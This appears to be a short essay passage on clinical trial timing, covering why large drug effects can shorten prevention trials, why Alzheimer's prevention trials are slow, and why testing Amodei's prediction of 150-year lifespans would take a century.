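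A very large effect can shorten even a prevention trial. Suppose that 1% of people on placebo develop a disease each year, and a drug prevents every case. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect ten cases in the placebo group and none in the drug group after a year. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about two of every 1,000 trials. Alzheimer's prevention trials are harder to shorten because the damage begins ten years or more before the symptoms. Participants who would fall ill in the first year already have this damage when the trial starts, so a drug that prevents it may come too late for them. In that case, the trial has to run until people who joined with healthy brains would have become ill.

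Amodei predicts that people could live to about 150. He concedes in a footnote that even if researchers achieved this within the decade, they might not know it yet. Some evidence could come quickly, because about 5% of 80-year-olds die each year and a trial with 2,000 of them could show in about 14 months that a drug halves their death rate. But a person's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years in later life, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years. It would take a century to find out whether someone who starts the drug at 50 will reach 150.
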